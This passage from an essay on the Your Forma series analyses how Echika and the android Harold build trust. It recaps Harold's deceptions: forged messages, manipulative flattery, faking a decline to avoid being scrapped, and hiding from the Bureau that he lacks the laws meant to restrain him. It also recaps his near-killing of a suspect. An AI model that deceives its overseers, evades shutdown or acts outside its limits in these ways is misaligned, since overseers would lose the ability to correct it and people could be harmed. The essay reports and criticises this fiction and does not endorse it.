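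Harold is just as devious in the next case, this time on the Bureau's behalf. In the anime, he traps Raissa, the leaker, with his forged messages from E. She has a grudge against the Bureau because of what brain-diving did to her brother. Her posts set off attacks, and in one of them a cat called Ganache appears to die, but it turns out to be an Amicus. When Harold exposes her, she threatens him with a butter knife, and her brother suddenly stirs.

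Police stings often involve this kind of deception, and Raissa was guilty. But E's followers had already attacked people because of messages like these, so Harold was again risking other people's safety. Cormack calls his methods "less-than-ethical" and notices that they seem to make Echika like him more. Perhaps his manipulation bothers her less when he aims it at someone else. Harold then tells her that realising she is his friend was "the sole merit of this case". He probably means it, but he is so good at telling people what they want to hear that it's hard to be sure.

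### What the secret costs

Echika's ability to dive drops suddenly in volume 3, and Crunchyroll's summary links this to the weight of the secret. The anime gives a less psychological explanation. As Cormack understands it, Raissa deliberately caused the decline and used a biohacker's cartridge to improve her own diving enough to take Echika's place. Another cartridge, made by Bigga, restores Echika's ability.

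The two explanations may be compatible if the summary describes what Echika believes at the start of the book. In that case, someone else took away her ability by sabotaging her, and the secret gave her a reason to blame herself.

The more lasting harm is that the partners can't talk honestly. Both know that the laws don't bind Harold, and each hides that knowledge from the other. When the police reopen the Nightmare of Petersburg case, Echika tells Harold she is worried that he will get hurt. He replies, "It would hurt me more not to be involved" (quoted by Cormack), and has her removed from the investigation. She doesn't mention her better reason to worry, which is that he might kill the murderer.

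Echika can't say so without revealing what Lexie told her. She can't warn the Bureau either, so it lets Harold, an android with no restraints, hunt for the person he most wants to hurt.

### The basement

After Echika leaves the case, someone phones her in Bigga's voice, says that Harold has approved a new lead, and sends her to a place with no signal. Sozon's brother, Nikolai, has already disappeared. Harold and the real Bigga work out that the kidnapper is using a biohacking device to change voices, and trace it to Shubin, a forensics officer (Sportskeeda, 2025). Shubin flees and crashes his vehicle, and Harold catches him. But the real Nightmare is Napolov, who threatened Shubin into helping and then tried to frame him, according to Anime Rants' *Spring 2025 Anime Episode Reviews Week 12* (2025).

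While Harold is chasing Shubin, Napolov takes Echika to the basement where Sozon died. He wants to kill her in front of Harold and relies on the Laws of Respect to keep Harold from interfering, but Harold shoots him twice.

Few people would have blamed Harold if he had stopped there. But in the last episode, he threatens to dismember the unconscious Napolov with an electric saw. When Echika shoots at Harold to stop him, he takes the gun from her and angrily pins her against the wall.

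Anime Rants' *Spring 2025 Anime Episode Reviews Week 13 (Final)* (2025) gives the fullest account of what they say next. Harold tells Echika that besides taking revenge, he wants to atone for failing to save Sozon. Killing Napolov would also guarantee that the authorities shut Harold down, so Echika is trying to prevent something close to a suicide. She pleads with him, more emotionally than at any earlier point in the series. They both finally admit what they know about his missing limits. Harold begins to cry without meaning to, and she holds him until he calms down.

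Napolov later shoots himself with a stolen gun and falls into a coma. When Echika dives into his memories, she confirms that he is the Nightmare but finds that a copycat killed Sozon. Harold had nearly killed Napolov for a murder someone else committed. If he had done it, Harold would probably have died for it too, and Sozon's killer would still have been free.

The scene is good evidence that Harold can stop himself. He had a weapon, a motive and enough strength, and nothing in his programming prevented him from using them. But he was about to cut up a helpless man, and it took a gunshot and a desperate appeal from his closest friend to change his mind. That friend may not be with him when he finds the copycat.

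Echika's judgement holds up fairly well. She was right that Harold would listen to her. She would also probably be dead if she had told the truth in London, because the Bureau would have replaced him with someone slower or with an Amicus that followed the rules, which is the kind Napolov had planned for. She couldn't have foreseen this when she lied, though, so it was mostly luck. The shot is more to her credit, because she didn't risk Napolov's life on Harold, however much she trusted him.

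### After the confession

In the anime, the confession brings the partners closer, and the finale ends with them investigating TOSTI together. Even Elena, Sozon's mother, thanks Harold for saving Nikolai.

Their relationship is more strained in the novels. By volume 5, according to Yen Press, Echika's "stubborn insistence" on protecting the secret has come between them. It is strange that Harold resents this, since he would be shut down if the secret came out. Perhaps he can see that keeping it is hurting her.

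In volume 6, Harold himself protects the secret by faking the decline that gets him reassigned. Yen Press' *Your Forma, Vol. 6* calls it the secret of his "neuromimetic system", apparently the novels' English name for the anime's Neural Emulation System. He is deceiving people again, but this time he gives up the partnership to do it. Echika has now broken the rules at least twice, and the second violation, her dive without a warrant, had no obvious connection to saving Harold's life.

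In volume 7, Lexie's leak undoes all this effort. Harold is about to be scrapped, which Echika had lied to prevent. The Bureau arrests her on false charges, although it could have truthfully charged her with falsifying her report if she does so in the novels as she does in the anime. To save them both, she has to exploit the rivalries inside the Alliance (according to Yen Press), which is the kind of plan Harold would come up with.

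Beneath the Tangles calls this the pair's "darkest chapter yet" but also says it has "a touch of android romance". It complains that some new characters work like a deus ex machina, which suggests that Echika gets convenient help. Both partners presumably survive, since Kikuishi's postscript looks ahead to their final chapter. But the leak can't be undone, and in the next book they will probably have to deal with a public that knows what Harold is.

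### Do readers and viewers believe it?

Reviewers of the novels mostly find the trust convincing. Silverman gave the first three volumes an A- and thinks most of the series' character growth comes from how Echika and Harold deal with each other. Volume 2 is Silverman's least favorite of the three, because its questions about AI and humanity are familiar, but the review still calls the development of both partners impressive. Anime UK News gave volume 2 nine out of ten. Its reviewer guessed the culprit early but stayed invested because Kikuishi's stories "hook you emotionally". Gaffney's irritation with Harold usefully tempers this praise, but it doesn't make the relationship less believable, because Echika finds him irritating too.

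The anime is harder to defend. Two critics reviewed its first episode for the same preview guide. Eisenbeis, who had read the first arc and much of the second in the manga, found it "truly heartwarming" when the partners looked back on their old hostility. Beckett, who hadn't read the volume that the anime skips, felt dropped into the middle of the story. Beckett argues that half the fun of mismatched partners is watching them learn to trust each other. The skipped volume probably explains much of the difference between the two reactions.

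Other reviewers agree. SFE says the production isn't strong enough to make up for the omission. Cormack calls episode 4, in which Echika decides to protect Harold, "all telling and no showing". This is probably the most damaging criticism, because the rest of the plot depends on that decision. A viewer who has never seen Echika hate Amicus can't appreciate how much she has changed, and might reasonably wonder why she would risk her career for a colleague who used her as bait.

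Kikuishi was more positive, and in the comment that Locksley published, promised a fresh look at the relationship for "even longtime readers". That may well be true, but it mainly benefits people who already know the relationship.

Anitrendz's *Your Forma Has One Major Flaw* gives a better argument for skipping volume 1. The reviewer suspects that the team couldn't have kept the first arc and still reached the Nightmare case without rushing everything in between. The reviewer considers that case arguably the best mystery in the series, and says its opening episode made Harold's story matter for the first time. The case also contains the hardest test of the partners' trust, which a season that showed how they became friends but ended before the basement would have left out.

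Some complaints about Echika would still apply if the season had included Volume 1. By Cormack's count, she gets herself kidnapped three times in the season, and the third time she falls for a faked phone call even though she already knows about digital copies of people.
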